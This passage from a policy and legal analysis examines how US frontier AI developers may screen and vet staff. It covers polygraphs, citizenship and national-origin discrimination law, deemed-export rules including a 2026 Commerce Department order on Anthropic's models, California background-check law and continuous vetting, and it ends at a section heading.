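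Deterrence is harder to assess, because nobody can count the spies whom polygraphs put off applying. The council accepted that polygraphs might deter people and draw out admissions, but pointed out that both effects depend on people believing the machine works. A trained foreign agent is the least likely to believe it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow, and the passes helped him keep his position. O'Neill (2026) writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that 27 years at the CIA left him wary of the certainty the tests can seem to offer.

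Polygraph programs can also harm honest people. Examiners who are rewarded for admissions will look for them, and Aftergood mentions a report that one agency pressed its examiners to extract intimate details. Agencies that have polygraphs also find new uses for them. In 2025 the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security turned to polygraphs to hunt for leakers, according to Axios' *Trump's paranoid security state* (2025). Employees at an AI company could reasonably fear that managers would use the tests to find out who had spoken to a journalist about safety.

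A private company can't lawfully use even the threat of a polygraph as a deterrent, because the Labor Department's rules forbid it to pretend that it might use one, even by leaving one in the interview room. It can still ask many of the same questions without the machine, including whether a candidate has a second job or has been approached by a foreign government, and then check the answers.

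## Can an AI company screen by nationality or citizenship?

An AI company in the United States cannot legally reject people because they were born in China, and it usually cannot reserve a job for US citizens. But it may need an export licence before it shows certain technology to some of its foreign staff. These duties conflict less than employers tend to assume, because the people who can see controlled technology without a licence are nearly the same people a company cannot reject over their citizenship. Companies mostly get into trouble by applying export rules to the wrong people, or by treating rules about access as rules about hiring.

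### Two bans on discrimination

The ban on citizenship discrimination is part of immigration law. Under *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, an employer with more than three staff may not fire or refuse to hire US citizens or nationals, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum because of their citizenship status. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of first becoming eligible. Most become eligible after five years. People on work visas don't have this protection.

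The same law also bars employers from favouring foreign workers. The government accused Facebook of reserving jobs for people on temporary visas, and the company agreed to a $14 million settlement over its visa and green card practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*.

An employer may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a Pentagon contract reserves classified work for citizens, a developer can reserve those jobs for citizens, but it can't use the contract to justify a citizens-only rule in the rest of the company. An employer may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, but this is of little use to a frontier developer because it rarely finds two equally qualified people for its most specialised jobs.

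Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. The ban covers hiring, firing, pay and assignments, and it also protects people on work visas.

The law distinguishes citizenship from national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII let a Texas clothing maker refuse to hire a Mexican citizen because she wasn't American. Nearly all the workers at the plant had Mexican ancestry, so the company wasn't avoiding people of Mexican origin. But the Court added that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An AI company that refused Chinese citizens but hired British and Indian citizens would find its rule hard to defend.

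Title VII has a national-security exception, but it applies only when a federal security programme, set up under a statute or executive order, imposes a requirement on a job and the person hasn't met it. A defence contractor can therefore refuse an engineer who fails to get a clearance that the job requires. A company's own security policy doesn't qualify, however real the threat, so a developer couldn't rely on the exception by adopting the SL5 draft's tiers.

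If a company hires a permanent resident but denies her access to model weights, Section 1324b may not protect her. Its main ban covers hiring, recruiting for a fee and firing, but does not mention assignments. Title VII would protect her if the company denied her access because she was born in China.

The civil penalties in section 1324b are small. A first offence carries a penalty of $250 to $2,000, before adjustments for inflation, for each person the company discriminated against. A judge can also order the company to hire that person with back pay, which would cost far more than the penalty if the person is an AI researcher.

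### How showing someone a file becomes an export

Two sets of regulations control most exports of sensitive technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

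The EAR and the ITAR both treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the text quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. If an engineer in San Francisco emails a controlled chip design to a French colleague in the same office, the email counts as an export to France. Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held.

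Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee or asylee. These four groups are almost the same as those that section 1324b protects from citizenship discrimination. The main difference is that permanent residents who wait too long to apply for citizenship lose that protection. They can still see controlled technology without a licence, so export law gives an employer no reason to reject them.

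The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) points out that neither the ITAR nor the EAR contains any hiring requirement. A company may employ a foreign person without a licence, provided that person has no access to anything that requires one.

Much of the work at an AI company needs no licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added an entry for advanced model weights to the export control list, but the Trump administration soon announced that it would not enforce the entry. Chip designs and many kinds of weapons-related information remain controlled. Just Security argues that a model's answers can also be controlled technology. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a nerve agent may receive controlled information if it does, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether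 it will.

#### Contacts instead of passports

Section 126.18 of the ITAR offers a way to judge foreign staff by more than their nationality. It was written for foreign companies that employ nationals of other countries and already have US permission to receive defence technology. Such a company can rely on security clearances its own government has given these employees. Otherwise, it must screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, and have them sign a confidentiality agreement.

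Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing dealings with its agents or nationals, business ties, a home there, and a salary from there. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee, but an employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk.

A British laboratory that received ITAR data under a US licence could use this rule for its own staff. A laboratory in California still needs a licence to give ITAR data to a Chinese engineer, but it can ask its staff the same screening questions.

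### General Motors and SpaceX

General Motors built cars with some export-controlled technology, so it had a legitimate reason to check which new employees were foreign persons. Until at least September 2021, it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, even though a green card already proves that its holder is not a foreign person. It had also combined this check with Form I-9, on which every US employer records that a new hire may legally work. Workers may choose which documents to show for that form, but General Motors did not give non-citizens that choice.

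The company paid $365,000 in 2023, according to the Justice Department. The company denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on whether it had. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* required the company to name a different employee to answer questions about each check, and to store the documents for each check separately, even when a worker had shown the same document for both. An AI company could make the same mistake without noticing, for example by asking every new hire to upload a passport to a single onboarding page.

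In August 2023, the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging that SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs and refused to hire them between 2018 and 2022. The jobs included cooks and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. SpaceX had claimed in job adverts that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders, but refugees and people granted asylum don't need a licence under that law either.

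SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said that export laws impose "strict limitations on who it can employ" (Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk's SpaceX*). It persuaded a federal court in Texas to freeze the case by arguing that the administrative judges who hear such complaints hold office unconstitutionally. In February 2025, a month into President Trump's second term, the Justice Department dropped the case for good before any judge had decided who was right (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*).

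The outcome is some evidence of how willing the government is to pursue such cases, but it doesn't change the law. Rejected applicants can still bring a complaint themselves, and the department still advises employers in its fact sheet not to use export rules to limit jobs to people with particular citizenships.

### Three applicants for one job

Suppose three people already living in the United States apply for a research job at a frontier developer. The job involves working with an unreleased model and occasionally testing whether it gives dangerous help with weapons.

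| Applicant | May the company reject them over citizenship status? | Over national origin? | Controlled technology under the EAR | Technical data under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, born in China, green card since 2024 | No, except to prefer an equally qualified citizen | No | No licence | No licence |
| Sun, Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa | Section 1324b doesn't stop it | No | Counts as an export to China | Counts as an export to China, which the State Department normally refuses |
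| Amini, citizen of Iran and later of Canada, on a work visa | Section 1324b doesn't stop it | No | Counts as an export to Canada | Counts as an export to both Iran and Canada |

Export law doesn't prevent **Zhao** from doing the whole job on her first day. If the role involves controlled technology, the company can ask to see her green card and should tell her why, but it can't demand her Chinese passport. It may ask about relatives abroad and outside income if it asks everyone who applies for the role. It might be justified in limiting her access because of her answers, but not because of where she was born.

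**Sun** is in a weaker position. Many US employers decline to sponsor visas, and section 1324b lets them. Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era civil rights law, might help him. Some courts have read it to forbid discrimination against non-citizens, but they disagree about whether it binds private employers. Title VII clearly protects him if the company rejects him for being Chinese.

If the company hires Sun, it has to separate the controlled parts of the job from the rest. Ordinary work with the model would not normally need a licence, but the weapons tests might. The company could apply for an EAR licence in his name, sending his CV so that officials can judge the risk that he would pass the technology on. It would have to keep him off the controlled work while it waited. An application for ITAR data would almost certainly fail. In such cases, Just Security advises excluding the employee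 from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from the model itself.

Amini's case shows how arbitrary the rules can be. The EAR use her most recent citizenship, which is Canadian, and most controlled technology can go to Canada without a licence. The ITAR also count her Iranian citizenship, so the State Department would normally refuse a licence. She could therefore be free to read one test result, while reading another would put her employer in serious violation. If she had been Canadian first and become Iranian later, both sets of rules would restrict her access. If she became a US citizen or permanent resident, her other citizenships would no longer affect her access under either.

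### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export either version to any country or release it to any foreign person inside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter.

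Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote in the letter that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

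Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order applied to the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, its later account). Its staff could still use older models. A company may not know even its employees' citizenship, because the documents they show for Form I-9 often don't reveal it.

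Anthropic's statement said the order covered "any foreign national". The legal definition excludes green card holders, as the Harvard Law Review notes, but most readers would assume the phrase includes them. A manager who relied on the statement could easily have locked out people like Zhao, whom the order did not cover.

Customers had the same problem with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that foreign employees might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a coding tool or automated agent that sends it requests in the background.

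On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption. The letter gave no such exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So for four days Anthropic's foreign staff were formally allowed to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

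Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported method. His announcement, which appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July.

#### Was it legal?

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website. Fable users receive its answers but not its weights. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

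When an employee handles the weights directly, opening the files probably does count as a release. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for the few engineers whose screening matters most than for the researchers and customers who only used the model. Even for the engineers, the department would have had to justify treating a Canadian and a Russian alike, since the regulation it cited is about military intelligence in a short list of countries.

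#### What has changed since

The government could send another letter to any developer. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters need no formal approval from other departments. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", and he expected more rules on the release of frontier models.

The bureau's main AI rule since then, announced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It covers Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, not the staff of American laboratories. It also formally deleted the unenforced list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. As of early December 2026, an American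 laboratory normally needs no licence to let a Chinese employee work with its weights, but the bureau could impose a licence requirement at short notice with a single letter.

### Technology control plans

Defence, chip and aerospace companies have employed foreign engineers under export rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six things in such a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

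Just Security's July 2026 article proposes that AI companies adopt these plans with one large change, which is to log what employees ask an internal model and what it answers. An aircraft maker can keep its controlled drawings in a locked folder and log who opens it, but this would not be enough for an AI company because a model can produce controlled information that was not in any folder.

Under the plan, Sun's employer might put the weapons tests in a separate project open only to a list of approved people. Sun's account could access the model but not the project. If he came across controlled information in his ordinary work, the logs would record it, and the company could voluntarily report it to the government. The logs would contain weapons information, so the company would have to restrict who can read them.

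The article proposes three depths of vetting, which depend on access and not on nationality:

- Most staff, such as a recruiter, would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would answer questions about substantive contacts.
- The few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would judge their answers by guidelines adapted from those for security clearances.

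This scheme is easier to defend in court than a nationality rule, and it focuses on the right people. It would work best if the company asked citizens and foreigners the same questions, since citizenship is a poor measure of foreign ties.

The word "contacts" needs care. Nearly every researcher who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, if only by telephoning their parents. A company that counted such calls against people would exclude most Chinese-born staff without ever mentioning nationality, and under Title VII it might have to prove that the practice was necessary. A fairer review would ask what the relatives do, whether anyone has approached the employee through them, and whether the employee would report it. (An outside firm that did this in California would have to follow the state's rules on background reports, and Just Security hopes federal agencies will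 take on the most confidential part.)

### Should Chinese nationals be kept out?

Before the June letter, administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected, according to reporting cited by Just Security. A narrower ban would cover only Chinese citizens, and only their access to model weights and the most valuable research.

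There is a serious argument for screening by nationality. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and its security services can threaten an engineer's family, which no American employer can prevent. A passport check is also cheap and depends little on the candidate's honesty, unlike an interview about foreign contacts. Prosecutors described Ding as a Chinese national, so a strict ban on Chinese nationals might well have kept him out of Google.

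But a ban would exclude every Chinese citizen to stop the few who would steal, and it would miss Americans under the same pressure. If it applied to existing staff, it would also push out people who know a laboratory's secrets, some of whom would presumably go to work in China. Congress or the government would have to impose it, because a company that adopted the ban on its own would risk a lawsuit.

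The talent at stake is hard to quantify. The estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated is too broad, since it includes Americans with a foreign degree. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security also cites MacroPolo's finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. That figure probably describes a small elite, since it can hardly include everyone with a Chinese degree who works on AI. None of these figures shows how many people with access to weights are Chinese citizens, which is what Senators Grassley and Banks asked the companies.

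Even so, a ban would give Beijing some help with recruitment. American laboratories draw heavily on people educated in China, and Beijing is trying to recruit the same people through programmes such as Qiming.

#### Lessons from the China Initiative

The United States has experience with investigations that begin with a person's ties to one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Its successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation.

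Many other cases had little to do with spying. Prosecutors charged some academics with hiding their links to Chinese institutions from their universities or grant agencies. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a few months later. MIT Technology Review counted about 150 defendants by December 2021. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and many defendants were abroad, where US courts couldn't reach them. The failure of several academic cases is stronger evidence that investigators were treating a tie to China as a sign of guilt.

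The department ended the initiative in February 2022. In its review, it found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed roughly 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities that winter. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. Still, most of the respondents had not been accused of anything. If a developer's vetting made its Chinese-born staff feel unsafe too, it could lose many of them, and those who stayed might hesitate to tell the security team about an awkward approach from a foreign official.

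The best-known academic convicted under the initiative was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who lied about his part in a Chinese talent programme. He was born in Philadelphia, so a rule against Chinese nationals would not have applied to him.

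## Do state background-check laws block counterintelligence checks?

California law lets an AI company check its staff for foreign influence, but it mostly stops the company from paying an outside firm to do so in secret. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group argued in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act in effect prevents these checks, because the person being checked can obtain the report. A counterintelligence assessment, he wrote, "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He is right about one common arrangement, hiring an outside firm, but the Act leaves a company several other ways to run the checks.

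### Which checks the Act covers

Section 1786.2 of the California Civil Code defines an investigative consumer report as one containing information about a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. A report on someone's foreign contacts, travel and outside income almost certainly qualifies. Reports limited to credit history are excluded and fall under a separate California law.

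The Act's main duties apply when an outside agency compiles the report for a fee. They cover promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring, so a developer can't avoid them by delaying the check until a new employee has started. In *Connor v. First Student, Inc.* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that the Act applied to checks that an outside agency had run for a school bus company on drivers it already employed.

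### Notice, consent and a copy

If a developer hires an outside firm to check everyone who is about to get access to model weights, section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires the developer to first give each person a written notice in a document that contains nothing else. The notice must explain the purpose and scope of the investigation and name the firm. Each person must then agree in writing.

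The developer must also give the applicant a box to tick to request a copy of the report. If he ticks it, the developer must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report. If the developer denies him the job, section 1786.40 of the Civil Code requires it to tell him so and identify the firm that prepared the report.

Even if Orlov doesn't tick the box, he can ask to inspect everything in the firm's file on him under section 1786.10 of the Civil Code, including details the firm left out of its report to the developer. The firm must identify any public records and commercial databases it used, but it can generally withhold its other sources unless he sues. He would therefore learn what a former colleague said about him but not the colleague's name, though he might guess it.

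### What an outside firm can't report

Some of the Act's limits on what the firm can report may hamper a counterintelligence check more than the copy does. Section 1786.18 of the Civil Code bars the firm from reporting most adverse information more than seven years old. The firm also can't report a damaging statement from an interview with a friend, neighbour or colleague unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm it with an independent source, or the person interviewed is the best possible source.

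Suppose the firm learns that Orlov secretly took money from a foreign talent programme nine years ago, and that a former colleague claims he advises a state laboratory in Moscow. The firm would have to leave out the old payment, and it could include the colleague's claim only if it met the rule on interviews. An official deciding on a security clearance could consider both.

The time limits don't apply if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for older records. A federal rule requiring such checks for people with access to model weights could therefore lift the limits without overriding the Act. No regulator has yet imposed such a rule on AI companies.

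### When the company suspects someone

An employer doesn't have to give notice, get consent or provide a copy of the report if it orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing or misconduct. A developer that finds signs that someone copied model weights can therefore hire outside investigators without warning the suspect. The Act doesn't specify how strong the suspicion must be. But having family abroad isn't misconduct, so a company can't use this exception to investigate everyone who does.

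A company can make the exception more useful by adopting a clear rule that staff must disclose second jobs and foreign payments. Hiding either then becomes misconduct, and a credible tip about a hidden payment becomes grounds for an investigation. Once Google learned of Linwei Ding's company in China, it could have hired a firm to search Chinese records about him without asking his permission.

The investigation may not stay secret once the company acts on its findings. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), some duties that follow an adverse decision still apply when the company suspects wrongdoing, so the suspect may learn which firm investigated him. His right to inspect the investigating firm's file also has no exception for suspected wrongdoing.

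### Checks by the company's own staff

The Act barely regulates in-house background investigations (Civil Code section 1786.55). The developer's own security team could phone Orlov's former colleagues, read Russian company registers and look up his publications without following the rules for outside firms. The former intelligence staff at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably know how to do this.

The company still has one duty under section 1786.53 of the Civil Code. If the team obtains a record of an arrest, indictment, conviction, civil suit, tax lien or unpaid judgment, the company must give Orlov a copy within seven days unless he has waived that right. During a misconduct investigation, it can wait until the investigation ends. If it takes action against him because of the record, it must give him a copy even if he signed the waiver. A note that his brother works for a foreign ministry isn't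 one of these records, so the Act wouldn't require the company to share it.

Other California laws also apply to in-house checks. The state's Fair Chance Act requires employers to take several steps before they ask about or rely on an applicant's criminal history, according to Littler's *California Courts Cannot Second-Guess the Outcome of an Employer’s Individualized Assessment*. California's privacy rules include limits on using AI to monitor or dismiss workers, which the governor signed in autumn 2026, as Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. They also include a right to request personal information, and the California Civil Code does not let people waive that right. Orlov might therefore get to see much of an in-house file anyway.

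In-house checks also require staff, and a small developer can't investigate applicants in a dozen languages. If it buys a ready-made profile of Orlov from a vendor instead, the vendor is probably a reporting agency, and the full rules apply again.

### What a mistake costs

Under section 1786.50 of the Civil Code, a company that breaks the rules on outside reports owes the person their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. The $10,000 minimum doesn't apply in class actions. The section also allows punitive damages if the violation was grossly negligent or wilful, which would be a serious risk for a company that deliberately ran secret checks.

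Small errors in a disclosure form can expose an employer to liability. Tina Parsonage applied to Wal-Mart in 2018 to be a sales associate. The company's 14-page disclosure listed six reporting agencies and gave a phone number for finding out which one it had used. Wal-Mart hired her and sent her the report, but she later sued because the form hadn't identified the right agency. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that she had suffered no harm. The California Court of Appeal revived it in February 2026, holding that a person can recover the $10,000 without proving any injury beyond the violation itself (*Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc.*). Her lawyer had filed similar claims against Wal-Mart for 141 people.

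On 29 April, a week after the Senate hearing at which Lyons spoke, the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Two justices voted to hear the case (*Results from the petition conference of 4/29/2026* (2026)).

If a developer made the same mistake with 200 engineers and each sued separately, it could owe $2 million plus their legal costs. It might owe more, because Seyfarth notes that courts have hardly addressed whether the $10,000 applies to each report or each violation. A frontier developer could afford these amounts, and could avoid the liability by naming one firm on a separate page.

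### Testing the claim

| Check | Under the Act |
|---|---|
| Secret report from an outside firm on someone not under suspicion | Forbidden |
| Outside report that includes most adverse facts over seven years old, or unconfirmed interview statements | Forbidden, with exceptions |
| Outside report with notice and consent | Allowed, but awkward because the person can read it |
| Outside investigation of suspected misconduct | Allowed without notice, though the person may see the file later |
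| In-house interviews and searches of foreign registers | Left open |
| In-house search of court records | Left open, but the person normally gets a copy |

Lyons's objection is to the rule in the third row. Whether that rule defeats the purpose of a check depends on who is being checked. A trained agent could tick the box, read the report and learn which of his ties the firm had missed. A foreign intelligence service could have several people apply, collect their reports and work out which sources the firm searches. Former colleagues may also be less candid if they think the candidate will recognise their words.

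But a private firm has fewer secrets to protect than Lyons suggests. It has no intercepted calls or informants in a foreign ministry. Most of what it can find comes from registers, social media and interviews, and Orlov already knows who his relatives and business partners are. The Act also lets the firm withhold the names of the people it interviewed, which are probably what most needs protecting. A check that Orlov can read is less useful against a professional spy, but it can still uncover an undisclosed company or a false CV.

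"Prevents" is therefore too strong. Just Security puts the point more carefully, writing that the Act's requirements "can prevent" such checks.

### Why people should see their files

The privacy case for the Act is that people can't correct a file they have never seen. The California Court of Appeal pointed out that a jobseeker whose report is wrong may never learn why the employer turned them down. That also makes the harm hard to prove, so the legislature set a fixed minimum payment. The minimum was $300 in 1975, and lawmakers raised it to $2,500 in 1998 and $10,000 in 2001 to give companies a stronger reason to comply.

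Errors can easily get into background reports. Parsonage's report listed a conviction for driving a commercial vehicle with a suspended licence, but the vehicle wasn't commercial. That difference would matter to an employer hiring drivers.

Errors in a counterintelligence report could do far more damage. Suppose the firm confuses an engineer with someone of the same name who studied at a Chinese military university. If she can read the report, she can quickly correct the mistake by producing her degree certificate. Otherwise, she loses the job, and the firm may repeat the mistake to the next laboratory that asks about her.

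Secrecy can also hurt the employer, which may lose a good engineer and never learn of its mistake. Even the government normally tells a contractor's employee why it is refusing a clearance, so it would be odd to keep a private company's file more secret.

### Remedies

Lyons asks Congress to let companies, particularly technology companies, check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence". The phrase comes from the rules for defence contractors, where it describes a company's owners and lenders. He doesn't explain in his testimony which ties would count against an individual or what would happen to someone who had them. Companies can already ask about foreign ties, subject to the rules on national-origin discrimination, so the main effect would come from his related proposal that Congress override the California Act with federal law. The power he describes isn't limited to people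 with sensitive access, so it could cover a recruiter as well as an engineer who handles model weights.

Just Security suggests a narrow preemption, in which Congress would override only the relevant procedural requirements of state law, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. This is a better fit, since few people at a developer can copy its weights. But to keep the reports secret, Congress would have to amend the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act as well. According to Sacramento County's *Summary of Your Rights Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, that law also lets people see their files and requires employers to tell them when a report counts against them.

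Congress could do so without removing every protection. It could keep the notice and consent requirements, which add little burden and reveal almost nothing, and replace the full copy of the report with a written summary and a chance to respond. The security clearance system already does something similar when it withholds an informant's identity.

Just Security's other proposal is for the government to keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would suit intelligence that a private firm could never collect, and it could build on a June 2026 presidential memorandum that offers AI companies help with vetting. The Act's definition of a reporting agency covers those that charge for their reports, so a free federal check would probably fall outside it, and Congress might not need to override California law.

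The recommendation would be harder to challenge than a private report. If officials confused Orlov with someone else, his employer would receive a "no" without a reason, and neither he nor his employer would know what to correct.

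## Is one check at hiring enough?

One check at hiring is not enough for people with privileged access, because most known insider threats developed after the person was hired, often years after. The US government now runs continuous automated checks on people with clearances, and an AI company can copy part of that system. But checks of records miss many insider threats, and a colleague's warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Closer monitoring also has drawbacks, including the risk that a company will use it against employees who criticise the company.

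### When insiders turn

Since the 1980s, PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Defense Department, has collected cases of Americans who spied. The first study in its series, Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), covered 117 people. The total rose to 150 in Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002) and to 209 in the fourth study, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017).

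Few of these people seem to have taken a job in order to spy. An exact share is hard to give, because Herbig worked from published sources, which rarely show what someone intended when they were hired. Aldrich Ames, a typical case, joined the CIA in 1962 and first sold secrets to Moscow in 1985, so even a perfect investigation at hiring would have cleared him.

There are exceptions. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there for sixteen years. Glenn Shriver took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to the CIA, which caught him during screening. Cases like Shriver's are a good reason to keep the check at hiring.

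The 67 people in the database who began spying after 1990 are the most relevant to companies today. Herbig found that 60% of them volunteered and 40% were recruited. A foreign intelligence service had approached most of the recruits, but family or friends had brought in two in five of them. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% among those who started in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and the wish to please someone. Most of the 67 (68%) received no payment.

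Those figures are a problem for any company that relies on credit reports. A credit report may identify someone who needs money, but a person who spies out of loyalty, or as a favour to a relative, may have good credit.

Herbig also considers personal crises, such as a divorce or a humiliating demotion, as possible triggers. A crisis like this may well push someone towards betrayal, but the database contains only offenders, so it can't show how many people go through one without betraying anyone. It also leaves out spies who were never caught, and most of the people in it worked for the government.

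In a 2012 study of 80 frauds in the US financial sector, researchers at CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the fraudsters had worked for their company for more than five years, on average, before they began. Employers then took another 32 months to notice. An earlier study by CERT and the US Secret Service covered 49 cases of computer sabotage. A specific event, usually a dispute or dismissal at work, triggered 92% of them, and 59% of the saboteurs had already left the company. About 30% had an arrest record, so a criminal-record check might have raised questions about some of them, but not most.

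CERT's research on stolen intellectual property is closer to the problem at AI companies. Most of the thieves took at least some of the material within about a month of resigning. The cases are old and come from employers who noticed the theft, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier developer. The timing probably does, since people who are about to leave have a reason to take their work with them.

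### How continuous vetting works

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with Secret clearances every ten years and people with Top Secret clearances every five. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of all federal vetting, is replacing these reviews with continuous vetting, as MeriTalk's *DoD Personnel Now Receiving Continuous Security Vetting* explains.

The gain in speed is easy to estimate. An arrest that happens at a random point in a ten-year cycle comes, on average, five years before the next review. In a five-year cycle the average wait is two and a half years. An automated check can pick up the arrest within days if the police record it promptly. (The real gain is smaller, because some people report their own arrests and some colleagues report them too.)

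The system searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. One source is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and sends a notice if the police arrest them. In February 2026, DCSA began extending Rap Back from a pilot group to contractors' staff more widely.

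Suppose Reyes, the missile engineer, falls behind on her debts two years after she gets her clearance. The system raises an alert, and DCSA staff check that it is valid and serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether she keeps her clearance. They may simply help her deal with the debt. Heather Green, a DCSA official quoted in Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce*, pointed out that people have unexpected medical bills.

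By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. Contractors and other industry employees now account for about 948,000, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, according to ExecutiveGov. Federal agencies plan to enroll staff in low-risk jobs during fiscal year 2027, according to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. Contractors' staff now complete a questionnaire every five years instead of undergoing the old reinvestigation.

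*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* puts the rate of new actionable alerts at about 1.13 per hundred people per quarter in late 2025. Across some 3.8 million people, that would be about 43,000 alerts a quarter. This rate measures how often the system produces alerts, not how many leaks it prevents. A more useful figure is the share of alerts about something nobody had already reported, which the government tracks in *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*.

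Auditors have mostly criticised the IT. GAO found that delays to a new system, the National Background Investigation Services, had slowed the extension of continuous vetting. The government now aims to finish developing the system in fiscal year 2027 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion on it. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts have stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

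### What Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw

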